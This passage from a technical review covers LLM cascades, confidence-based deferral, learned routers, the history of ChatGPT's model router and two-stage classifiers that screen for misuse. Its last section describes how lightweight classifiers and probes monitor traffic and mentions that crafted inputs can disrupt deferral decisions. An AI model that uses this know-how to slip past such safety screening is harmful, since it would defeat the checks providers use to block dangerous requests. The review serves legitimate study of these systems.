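Two-model cascades beat the best single model within budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points in every case. Raising the limit from two models to three, four or five didn't improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

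The gains from adding a second model are measured at equal budgets, not equal spending. If the budget is 15 units per query and the models cost 1 and 20, an operator limited to one model must use the small one and leave 14 units unspent. A cascade can use the whole budget by deferring 70% of queries. Bouchard found that, with one of the scores, the cascades spent more than the single models by 35% to 60% of the budget. Sending random queries to the large model would also use the unspent budget, so the confidence score doesn't account for the whole gain.

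Longer cascades failed partly because the search overfitted. Raising the limit on the number of models still allows shorter cascades, so it can't lower accuracy on the half of the data used for the search. With a limit of three, the search picked a three-model cascade at 8% to 89% of budgets, depending on the benchmark, but its small advantage mostly disappeared on the other half. The overfitting was clear with scores trained on text embeddings to predict the next model's improvement, which lost 4.5 points on SimpleQA when the limit rose from two models to five. These scores had given the largest two-model gains on three benchmarks.

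Overfitting is only part of the explanation, because longer cascades had little to gain. When Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, which favours longer ones, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget. On four of the five benchmarks, it added no more than half a point at over 99% of budgets. When cascades could use up to three models, at most 7.5% of questions on average reached the third.

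An operator who wants three models must divide the budget between two thresholds. Bouchard proved that at the best setting, deferring the inputs right at either threshold gains the same accuracy per unit of expected further cost. Suppose deferring the borderline inputs at the first threshold gains 4 points of accuracy on them and costs 2 units each, while at the second it gains 10 points and costs 20 units each. The first threshold gives 2 points per unit and the second 0.5, so the operator should defer more at the first and less at the second. A search based on this rule came within 0.12 points of the exhaustive search on new questions.

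The study was limited to a single pool of models and left out scores that require extra answers, such as agreement among samples. Its results are averages over budgets, so a longer cascade could still be best at a particular budget. On new questions, with one score, two-model cascades overspent at 26% to 50% of budgets, by 1% to 5% on average.

### Ranking both models' answers

Bouchard's identity measures how much a cascade loses when the small model is also unsure about questions that the large model gets wrong. For two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the gain over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, is

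$$p_1(1-p_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - p_2(1-p_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Both AUROCs use the small model's confidence score. $A_1$ measures how well this score separates the small model's right answers from its wrong ones, and $A_2$ measures how well the same score separates the large model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose the accuracies are 0.70 and 0.85 and the AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.70. The first term is 0.21 × 0.30 = 0.063 and the second is 0.1275 × 0.20 = 0.0255, so the cascade beats random deferral by 3.75 points on average. If $A_2$ rises to 0.85, the second term becomes 0.0446. The gain then falls by about half, to 1.8 points, even though the score detects the small model's mistakes as well as before.

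For the proof, let each input have a rank $\rho$ between 0 and 1, from least to most confident. The system defers an input at every deferral rate above $\rho$, which is a share $1-\rho$ of all rates between 0 and 1. Random deferral would defer it half the time, so the difference is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \rho$. The total gain is the average over inputs of this difference times the change in correctness from deferring the input. This average equals the covariance of rank with the small model's correctness minus the covariance of rank with the large model's. Each covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average rank between right and wrong answers, which equals the AUROC minus one half.

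The ten-input example from the first section confirms the formula. The small model has an accuracy of 0.7 and an AUROC of 17/21, so its term is 0.065. The large model gets only input 3 wrong, and the small model's confidence on that input is its third highest. The large model's AUROC is therefore 2/9, and its term is −0.025. The formula gives a gain of 9 points, and so does averaging the deferral curve directly. The gain is large because the small model happens to be confident on the one input that the large model gets wrong.

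The weight $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as a model's accuracy $p$ approaches 1. With a large model that is right 98% of the time, the second term can't exceed 0.01, so only the ranking of the small model's own answers matters much.

With real scores, the second term can cancel almost all of the first. On MATH, the lowest token probability had an average AUROC of 0.685 for predicting the first model's correctness and 0.676 for the second's, and the gain over random deferral was about 0.3 points. Two-model cascades using this score still beat single models by 2.3 points. Most of that gain probably came from using more of the budget, since deferring by this score was hardly better than deferring at random.

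### Simulated confidence scores

To find out what kind of confidence score would make a third model useful, Bouchard kept the models' real answers and costs but replaced their scores with artificial ones, built from the answer labels to predict each model's correctness at a chosen AUROC. At an AUROC of 0.5 or 0.6, adding a third model lowered accuracy on every benchmark. At 0.9, it raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.44 to 1.07 points.

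Bouchard then mixed each question's difficulty into the scores while keeping the AUROC at 0.9. Difficulty was the share of the other seven models that got the question wrong. The table compares scores with no difficulty mixed in to scores with as much as the method allowed.

| Benchmark | AUROC for later answer: without | With | Gain over random deferral (points): without | With | Gain from a third model (points): without | With |
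|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 1.4 | +0.81 | −0.15 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5.7 | 2.0 | +1.07 | −0.04 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.9 | −1.1 | +0.44 | −0.05 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.2 | −1.8 | +0.57 | −0.08 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 0.89 | 5.3 | −0.1 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

All these scores are equally good at detecting the current model's mistakes. The more they reflect difficulty that the models share, the better they also predict the later model's mistakes, and the benefit of deferral shrinks, as the identity implies. On three benchmarks, using the score to decide when to defer became worse than deferring at random. The gain from a second model over a single one also fell but stayed positive.

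No operator can compute these artificial scores, because they require the correct answers. The real scores had an average AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80 at the first step. For longer cascades to be worthwhile, scores would therefore need to be more accurate and more specific to one model.

Bouchard also tested whether an unlucky spread of prices explained the result, by changing the six middle models' prices in nine ways. With a real score, a third model still lowered accuracy slightly on four benchmarks under every set of prices. On TriviaQA, it raised accuracy under all nine, by up to 0.81 points.

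### When the larger model is not better

The more expensive model in a cascade isn't always more accurate. On MMLU, the most accurate model in Bouchard's pool was GPT-oss-20B, which cost about a ninth as much per question as the most expensive one.

With specialised training, a small model can be more accurate than a larger general one. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of clinical trials and classify each outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or not significantly different. It was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test questions. Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google nearly eight times its size, was right on 87.5% when given the same text.

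Gemma was right on only 37 of the questions that the small model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that it got right. Even a perfect deferral rule could therefore raise accuracy to no more than 95.7%. Real rules had a much harder task:

| Share deferred | Accuracy when deferring the least confident | Accuracy when deferring at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
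| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% |

At 10%, the cascade answers eight more questions correctly than the small model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The cascade would raise the price of 1,000 questions from $0.30 to about $0.54, based on Li's measurements of GPU cost. At 30% and 50%, choosing by confidence is worse than choosing at random.

Bouchard's identity helps explain this. The weight $p(1-p)$ is 0.068 for the small model and 0.109 for Gemma, so the score has to rank the small model's answers much better than Gemma's just to match random deferral. If its AUROC is 0.90 for the small model, it beats random deferral only if its AUROC for Gemma is below 0.75. A second rule, trained to choose which questions to defer, did no better than plain confidence. Li notes that there are few questions to train such a rule on.

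Before training the released model, Li decided that it would not defer any inputs, because deferral had lowered an earlier version's accuracy at every rate tested. Abstaining was far more useful. If a reviewer accepts the 80% of answers with the highest confidence and checks the rest by hand, 2.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. The comparison puts Gemma at a disadvantage, because it had no training on the task and answered without reasoning first. A larger model that reasons, or that has had the same training, might be worth deferring to.

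### Asking the same model again

The money spent on deferring an input could instead pay for another attempt by the small model. For the label-choosing models of Li and Chen, a second pass with the labels reordered barely helped. Asking again with a shorter list of labels reached at best 66.8% accuracy on the same 250 customer requests, at 1.44 times the cost of a single pass. Deferring the requests with the lowest confidence to a model five times as large reached 68.4% at 1.28 times the cost, and 76.0% at 2.4 times.

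Asking a small model again with a shorter list of labels fails because these models rank the labels almost the same way whatever the list contains. Deleting the same labels from the first ranking gives nearly the same result without a second pass. A larger model can add knowledge that the small one lacks. On MMLU, averaging 32 passes of the smallest model gave 46.0% accuracy, while one pass of the model five times its size gave 72.4%.

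Deferral still needs a useful confidence score. Li and Chen found that deferring by confidence beat random deferral by 2.0 to 7.2 points on all five additional datasets for one family of models, but not on every dataset for another.

The cost formula in their paper, $1 + (u-1)r$ for a larger model that costs $u$ times as much, omits the small model's pass on deferred inputs. The costs they report instead fit $1 + ur$, the formula for a cascade.

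These results may not carry over to models that write text. Such a model can reason differently on each attempt, so a second answer may contain something new. Moslem and Kelleher describe BEST-Route, which samples several answers from a small model, picks the best one with a separate scoring model, and uses a larger model only for harder queries.

### Letting early models abstain for the whole cascade

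If neither model is likely to be right, abstaining straight away uses the least computation. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) gives two confidence thresholds to every model except the last. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, for example, the small model returns its answer if its confidence is 0.9 and passes the input to the large model if it is 0.5. If its confidence is 0.2, the whole system abstains without running the large model.

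Early abstention, in which the small model abstains without passing the query on, is useful because both models find some of the same queries hard. A score that also predicts the large model's mistakes is a poor guide to deferral, but it helps identify deferrals that would be wasted. Suppose the large model would abstain on 30% of queries, and the small model abstains early on a fifth of those, or 6% of all queries. If the large model would also have abstained in four out of five cases of early abstention, the small model abstains early on 7.5% of all queries, including 1.5% that the large model would have answered. If each early abstention saves nine tenths of the usual cost of a query, the total cost falls by 6.75%, while the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

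Zellinger and colleagues tested 16 two-model cascades of Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen models on six benchmarks. They compared early abstention with abstention by the last model only, using a loss that adds up errors, cost and abstentions:

$$\text{loss} = P(\text{wrong answer}) + \lambda_c \times \text{average cost} + \lambda_a \times P(\text{abstain})$$

The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_a$ express how much the operator minds cost and abstention compared with errors. For each of many combinations of weights, the best thresholds were chosen on about 300 examples, and the loss was measured on about 1,000 others.

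Early abstention reduced the loss by 2.2% on average. Cost fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1 percentage points. The loss fell most, by 7.3%, on XSum, a set of news summaries, and rose by 2.0% on TriviaQA. Results also varied between cascades. In the cascade from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, early abstention lowered the loss by 3.7% on MMLU but raised it by 16.9% on TriviaQA.

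The 5.0% reduction in errors is small in absolute terms. On average, wrong answers fell only from 13.7% to 13.0% of all queries. Since abstentions rose by 4.1 points, right answers must have fallen by about 3.4 points. The operator is therefore mainly giving up right answers to save money. This is consistent with the gains appearing at weights where cost matters and abstention carries only a mild penalty.

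An operator can add a final abstention threshold to any finished cascade that reports a confidence score with its answer. Early abstention requires the small model's score before the large model runs, so a customer who buys a cascade as a closed service can't add it.

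## Routers and staged classifiers in deployed products

A router chooses a model based on little more than the prompt, which avoids the cost of a small model's attempt that would then be discarded. The saving is small. With the earlier prices of 1 unit for the small model and 20 for the large one, a router that sends 25% of queries to the large model costs 5.75 units per query, against 6 for a cascade that defers the same share. The difference in waiting time is easier to notice, since a hard query in the earlier example takes five seconds with a router and six with a cascade.

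However, the router cannot use the information in the small model's answer. A prompt indicates its topic, length and rough difficulty, but not whether a particular model will answer it incorrectly.

### Training a router

Many routers predict each model's chance of success and weigh it against the price. If $\hat p_i(x)$ is the predicted chance that model $i$ answers query $x$ correctly, and $c_i$ is its cost in units where an error costs 1, the router picks the model with the highest

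$$\hat p_i(x) - c_i$$

Unlike the deferral rule for cascades, this formula counts the small model's cost too, because the small model hasn't run yet.

The simplest way to get the predictions is the nearest-neighbour method, or kNN. The router turns the query into an embedding, finds the closest past queries on which every model has been tested, and uses each model's share of right answers on them as its estimated chance of being right. If the small model was right on 14 of the 20 nearest queries and the large one on 18, the estimates are 0.70 and 0.90. The router then picks the large model if its extra cost, measured on the same scale as accuracy, is less than 0.20.

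Other routers learn a formula. Moslem and Kelleher describe IRT-Router, which borrows from the theory behind school tests. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a discrimination (how sharply the question separates strong from weak) for each query. In the classical version of that theory, the chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

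for ability $\theta$, difficulty $b$ and discrimination $a$. With a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5, a model of ability 1 has an 18% chance and a model of ability 3 has an 82% chance.

Open-ended requests often have no right answer, so RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2025) learns from preferences instead. Its main data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses to the same prompt. The router predicts the probability that a strong model's response beats a weak model's, and training maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. If the router gives the strong model a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the person preferred the strong model and 1.61 when they preferred the weak one. The operator sends a query to the strong model when the predicted probability is high enough.

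Ong et al. added comparisons judged by a language model, which substantially improved the routers. They tried four designs, and the most efficient was matrix factorization, which represents queries and models as short lists of numbers and scores how well they match. But a person comparing two responses may prefer the better-written one even if it is wrong, so a router trained on preferences can learn to choose models for their style. Meta-Router, also in the survey, corrects for this bias by combining many preference comparisons with a few more reliable labels.

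Logs from a running product have another bias, because each query went to only one model. Suppose the old system sent hard queries to the large model, which got 70% right, and easy ones to the small model, which got 90% right. A router trained on these logs without adjustment could rate the small model higher. Tsiourvas et al. (2025) adjust for how the old system assigned queries. The alternative is to run every model on every training query, which is expensive and has to be repeated whenever a model is added.

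### Learned routers against simple baselines

The more elaborate routers have improved little on the lookup method. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that kNN matched or beat complex learned routers while running 13 to 14 times faster. When the test queries differed from the training queries, kNN lost 2.63 points, compared with 6.67 for the complex methods. Learned routers may still be useful for unusual queries that have few close neighbours, according to the paper.

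*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared kNN with 11 trained routers on five benchmarks. The trained routers improved on kNN by at most 0.006 on a measure of how well each router ranked the models for a single query. They had no clear advantage on hard queries, where predicting individual models' success matters most. All of these routers use the same kind of query embedding and the same training labels, so a more complicated router may have little more to learn from them.

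*LLMRouterBench* (2026) is the largest of these comparisons, with over 400,000 recorded results from 33 models on 21 datasets. Most routing methods performed similarly, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All performed far worse than a perfect router, mainly because they sent inputs to models that failed when another model in the pool could answer.

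*RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) used ten of this benchmark's datasets and 13 models. Some of its results are below, with costs relative to using GPT-5 for everything.

| Method | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for every query | 65.1 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B for every query | 54.7 | 6% |
| A random model for each query | 51.8 | 40% |
| HybridLLM | 65.1 | 100% |
| FrugalGPT | 66.4 | 100% |
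| GraphRouter | 66.4 | 101% |

HybridLLM has exactly the same score as GPT-5 on all ten datasets, so it apparently sent almost everything to GPT-5. GraphRouter matches GPT-5 exactly on six, and its whole gain comes from one set of software-engineering tasks, where it scored 30 and GPT-5 scored 16. None of the three routers saved much money at these settings, though other settings might save more at some loss of accuracy. Random routing is also a weak baseline, since using one cheap model for everything scored higher at about a seventh of the cost.

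In the same results, a very crude router that always used the best single model for each dataset would average 69.1, above all three routers. That figure is optimistic because the crude router chooses models by their test scores, but it suggests that recognising the type of task can improve results a lot and that the three routers missed part of that gain.

### Choosing beforehand and checking afterwards

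A router can't switch models after a bad answer, and a cascade has to start with its first model even when another is clearly better suited to the query. Cascade routing, which Dekoninck et al. introduced in 2025, removes both restrictions. The system uses the prompt to choose a first model, examines the answer, and then either stops or runs any other model in the pool. It needs estimates of the likely quality of each model's answer and of the quality of the answer it already has.

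Suppose a programming question arrives, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. A small general model has a predicted 0.60 chance of success at a cost of 0.01, a programming model has 0.70 at 0.03, and a large model has 0.90 at 0.25. The programming model answers first because it has the highest chance of success minus cost (0.67, against 0.59 for the small model and 0.65 for the large one). If the check gives its answer a 0.95 chance of being correct, the system stops. If the check gives 0.30, the system also lowers its estimate for the large model, perhaps to 0.80. Running the large model would still raise the chance of success by 0.50 at a cost of 0.25, so the system continues. A plain router would have returned the low-scoring answer, and a fixed cascade would have run the small general model first.

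The method depends heavily on both estimates, and a more accurate estimate doesn't always produce a better decision. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the actual value of continuing is 0.10 and that of stopping is 0. One estimator gives −0.10 for continuing and 0 for stopping, while another gives 0.25 and 0.15. The first has the smaller squared error (0.040 against 0.045), but it makes the system stop and miss a gain of 0.10. With the second, the system correctly continues.

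Their method therefore skips the quality estimates. They train a network by reinforcement learning to either stop or pick a model it hasn't used yet. The reward combines the answer's score and the money saved. They report a better trade-off between performance and cost than strong baselines, and the network can use new models without retraining. It still has to learn from scored tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem of requests that nobody can grade.

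### The router in ChatGPT

The most widely used router was the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router between them. The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Once a user hit a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over.

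Two of those signals depend on users noticing a problem. When a user manually switches to the reasoning model, OpenAI can infer that the router probably chose badly. But a user who believes a wrong answer from the fast model won't switch, and may even prefer that answer.

On 8 August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5's router, the "autoswitcher", had been out of service for part of the previous day, when the model launched. He said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports the post alongside Altman's promises to address a wave of complaints. Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting the router's decision boundary, would show more clearly which model was answering, and would make it easier to request reasoning manually. By 12 August, ChatGPT offered users a choice of "Auto",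 "Fast" and "Thinking" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*).

In September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the router would soon also send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Willison (2025) reproduces a later statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that OpenAI had begun testing a system that switched models for single messages on sensitive and emotional topics, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that these topics covered more than acute distress.

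Many subscribers objected. One quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model that suits their own tolerance for risk. Some needless switches are hard to avoid because acute distress is rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows it, and a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged messages would come from someone in distress, and the other 92% would be switched needlessly to a model the user didn't choose. OpenAI may consider this acceptable because missing a person in crisis is much worse than an unwanted switch.

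According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, by 3 October an updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, handled conversations with users in distress as well as the reasoning model did. OpenAI now routed messages showing distress, if sent under Auto or a non-reasoning model, to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model so that users would get a helpful reply sooner.

OpenAI then removed automatic routing by difficulty in steps. On 11 December 2025, it did so for free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest plan, who would get the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI said the aim was "to maximize choice", while Gizmodo attributed the change to cost-cutting in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Both explanations can be true. Users could already select reasoning manually, so only the default changed, and a cheaper default saves money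 when users don't change it.

In March 2026, Auto became an option under a "Configure" menu for paying users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in August, one model began to produce both quick and deeper answers for the Plus and Pro plans, and users could set the amount of reasoning with a slider. This left little use for a router beyond predicting the right slider setting. On 14 September, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for those plans too, but kept automatic switching for safety.

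At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described a slider for paying users and a "Think" button for free and Go users. Business workspaces still had a setting that adds reasoning automatically, and ChatGPT could still switch users to another model because of usage limits. Voice conversations kept a form of deferral. Since September, OpenAI has let the speech model pass searches and difficult questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

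OpenAI's retreat from routing shows how visible a router's mistakes are in a consumer product. Users accept a wait when they have asked for more reasoning, but they blame the product when they get a weak answer from a model they didn't choose. The retreat doesn't show that routing by difficulty can't work, since a single model that adjusts its own effort removes much of the need for it.

Companies that sell models to developers have kept similar systems. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) cite Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which uses a language model to choose between small, fast models and GPT-5 and reportedly cuts inference costs by up to 60%. Lemony.ai publishes Cascadeflow, an open-source cascade that checks a cheap model's output before deciding whether to call a more expensive one, and reports savings of up to 85%. Both figures are best cases, like FrugalGPT's 98%.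 Moslem and Kelleher describe vLLM Semantic Router, which uses a small classifier to decide which queries need step-by-step reasoning, much as ChatGPT's router did.

### When the provider pays and the user waits

A developer who builds a cascade pays for the compute and also bears the consequences of errors. In a chat subscription, the provider pays for the compute, while the user pays a flat fee and bears the consequences of a bad answer. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) studies this conflict as a game. The provider first decides which of two models gets a task and how often to escalate after the standard model fails. The user then decides whether to retry after a failure or give up. If the user gives up, the provider incurs a penalty, because that user may cancel the subscription.

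Suppose a solved task is worth $1 to the user. The standard model solves it in 40% of attempts, and each attempt costs the provider 1 cent and the user 20 cents' worth of time. The reasoning model solves it in 80% of attempts, and each attempt costs the provider 10 cents and the user 30 cents' worth of time. Both models are worth using, so the user keeps trying until the task is done.

| Model | Attempts on average | Provider's compute | User's time | Total |
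|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5 | 2.5 cents | 50 cents | 52.5 cents |
| Reasoning | 1.25 | 12.5 cents | 37.5 cents | 50 cents |

The provider picks the standard model because it has the lower compute cost per solved task, but the user would prefer the reasoning model, which also has the lower total cost. This conflict is worse when users are patient, because the provider has no reason to spend more on a user who never gives up.

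Escalation matters when only the reasoning model is worth the wait. If an attempt has an average value of $\xi_1 < 0$ to the user with the standard model and $\xi_2 > 0$ with the reasoning model (the chance of success times the value of the task, minus the delay), the user stays only if the provider escalates after at least this share of failures:

$$s_0 = \frac{-\xi_1}{\xi_2/p_2 - \xi_1}$$

where $p_2$ is the reasoning model's success rate. With values of −10 and +30 cents and a success rate of 80%, the share is 21%. A provider that wants to keep the user but spend little has no reason to escalate much more often than that.

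Mahmood also finds that a provider can gain by making its models slower. In the case from the table, a delay costing the user the equivalent of more than 40 cents would make them quit after one failed attempt with the standard model. The provider would then spend 1 cent plus 60% of the penalty for losing a user. That total is below 2.5 cents only if the penalty is also below 2.5 cents, so the provider has an incentive to slow its models only where an abandoned task rarely leads to a cancelled subscription.

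In nearly all cases, the provider's best policy in this game is to pick one model and never escalate. This doesn't contradict the earlier results for cascades, because in the game each model has a fixed success rate for the task and the provider escalates at random after a failure, with no confidence score to show which answers need it. The game also assumes that users recognise every failure and can predict the provider's policy. Real users miss some errors, and those errors have no immediate consequence for the provider, so the conflict could be stronger than it is in the game. No experiment has tested whether providers behave this way. The analysis supports giving users a manual control, because it lets them weigh their own time against the quality of the answer.

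### Screening for misuse in two stages

Companies also arrange classifiers in a cascade to detect dangerous requests, such as requests for help making weapons. Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every exchange wastes most of that compute. A lighter classifier can examine every exchange and pass only the doubtful ones to the compute-intensive one. The first stage can clear an exchange, but only the second can block it, much as the early stages of the Viola and Jones face detector could only rule out image windows.

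Suppose the first-stage check uses 1 unit of compute and the second-stage check uses 100. If the first stage sends 2% of exchanges to the second, the system uses an average of 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per exchange instead of 100. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't bother the user, so the operator can set a low threshold there. If the second stage wrongly blocks one in 50 of the harmless exchanges it receives, the system blocks about 0.04% of harmless traffic. But misses add up across stages, so if each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the system catches about 90%.

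Anthropic built such a system for its Claude models and described it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute, which judges the response together with the preceding conversation. Linear probes save some compute by using activations that the model has already computed. The complete system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used a fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's baseline, a single classifier that examines whole exchanges. Anthropic's first version, from 2025, had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%.

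Google DeepMind reports a similar combination in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), which focuses on requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, presumably because a short harmful passage has little effect on an average over thousands of tokens. New probe designs improved results on long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to work on other kinds of input. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Google drew on this work for the probes it now runs in Gemini.

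In every system in this section, a low-compute component decides when a high-compute one runs. Sun and colleagues showed in May 2026 that people can craft inputs that disrupt such deferral decisions, lowering a cascade's accuracy or raising its cost.
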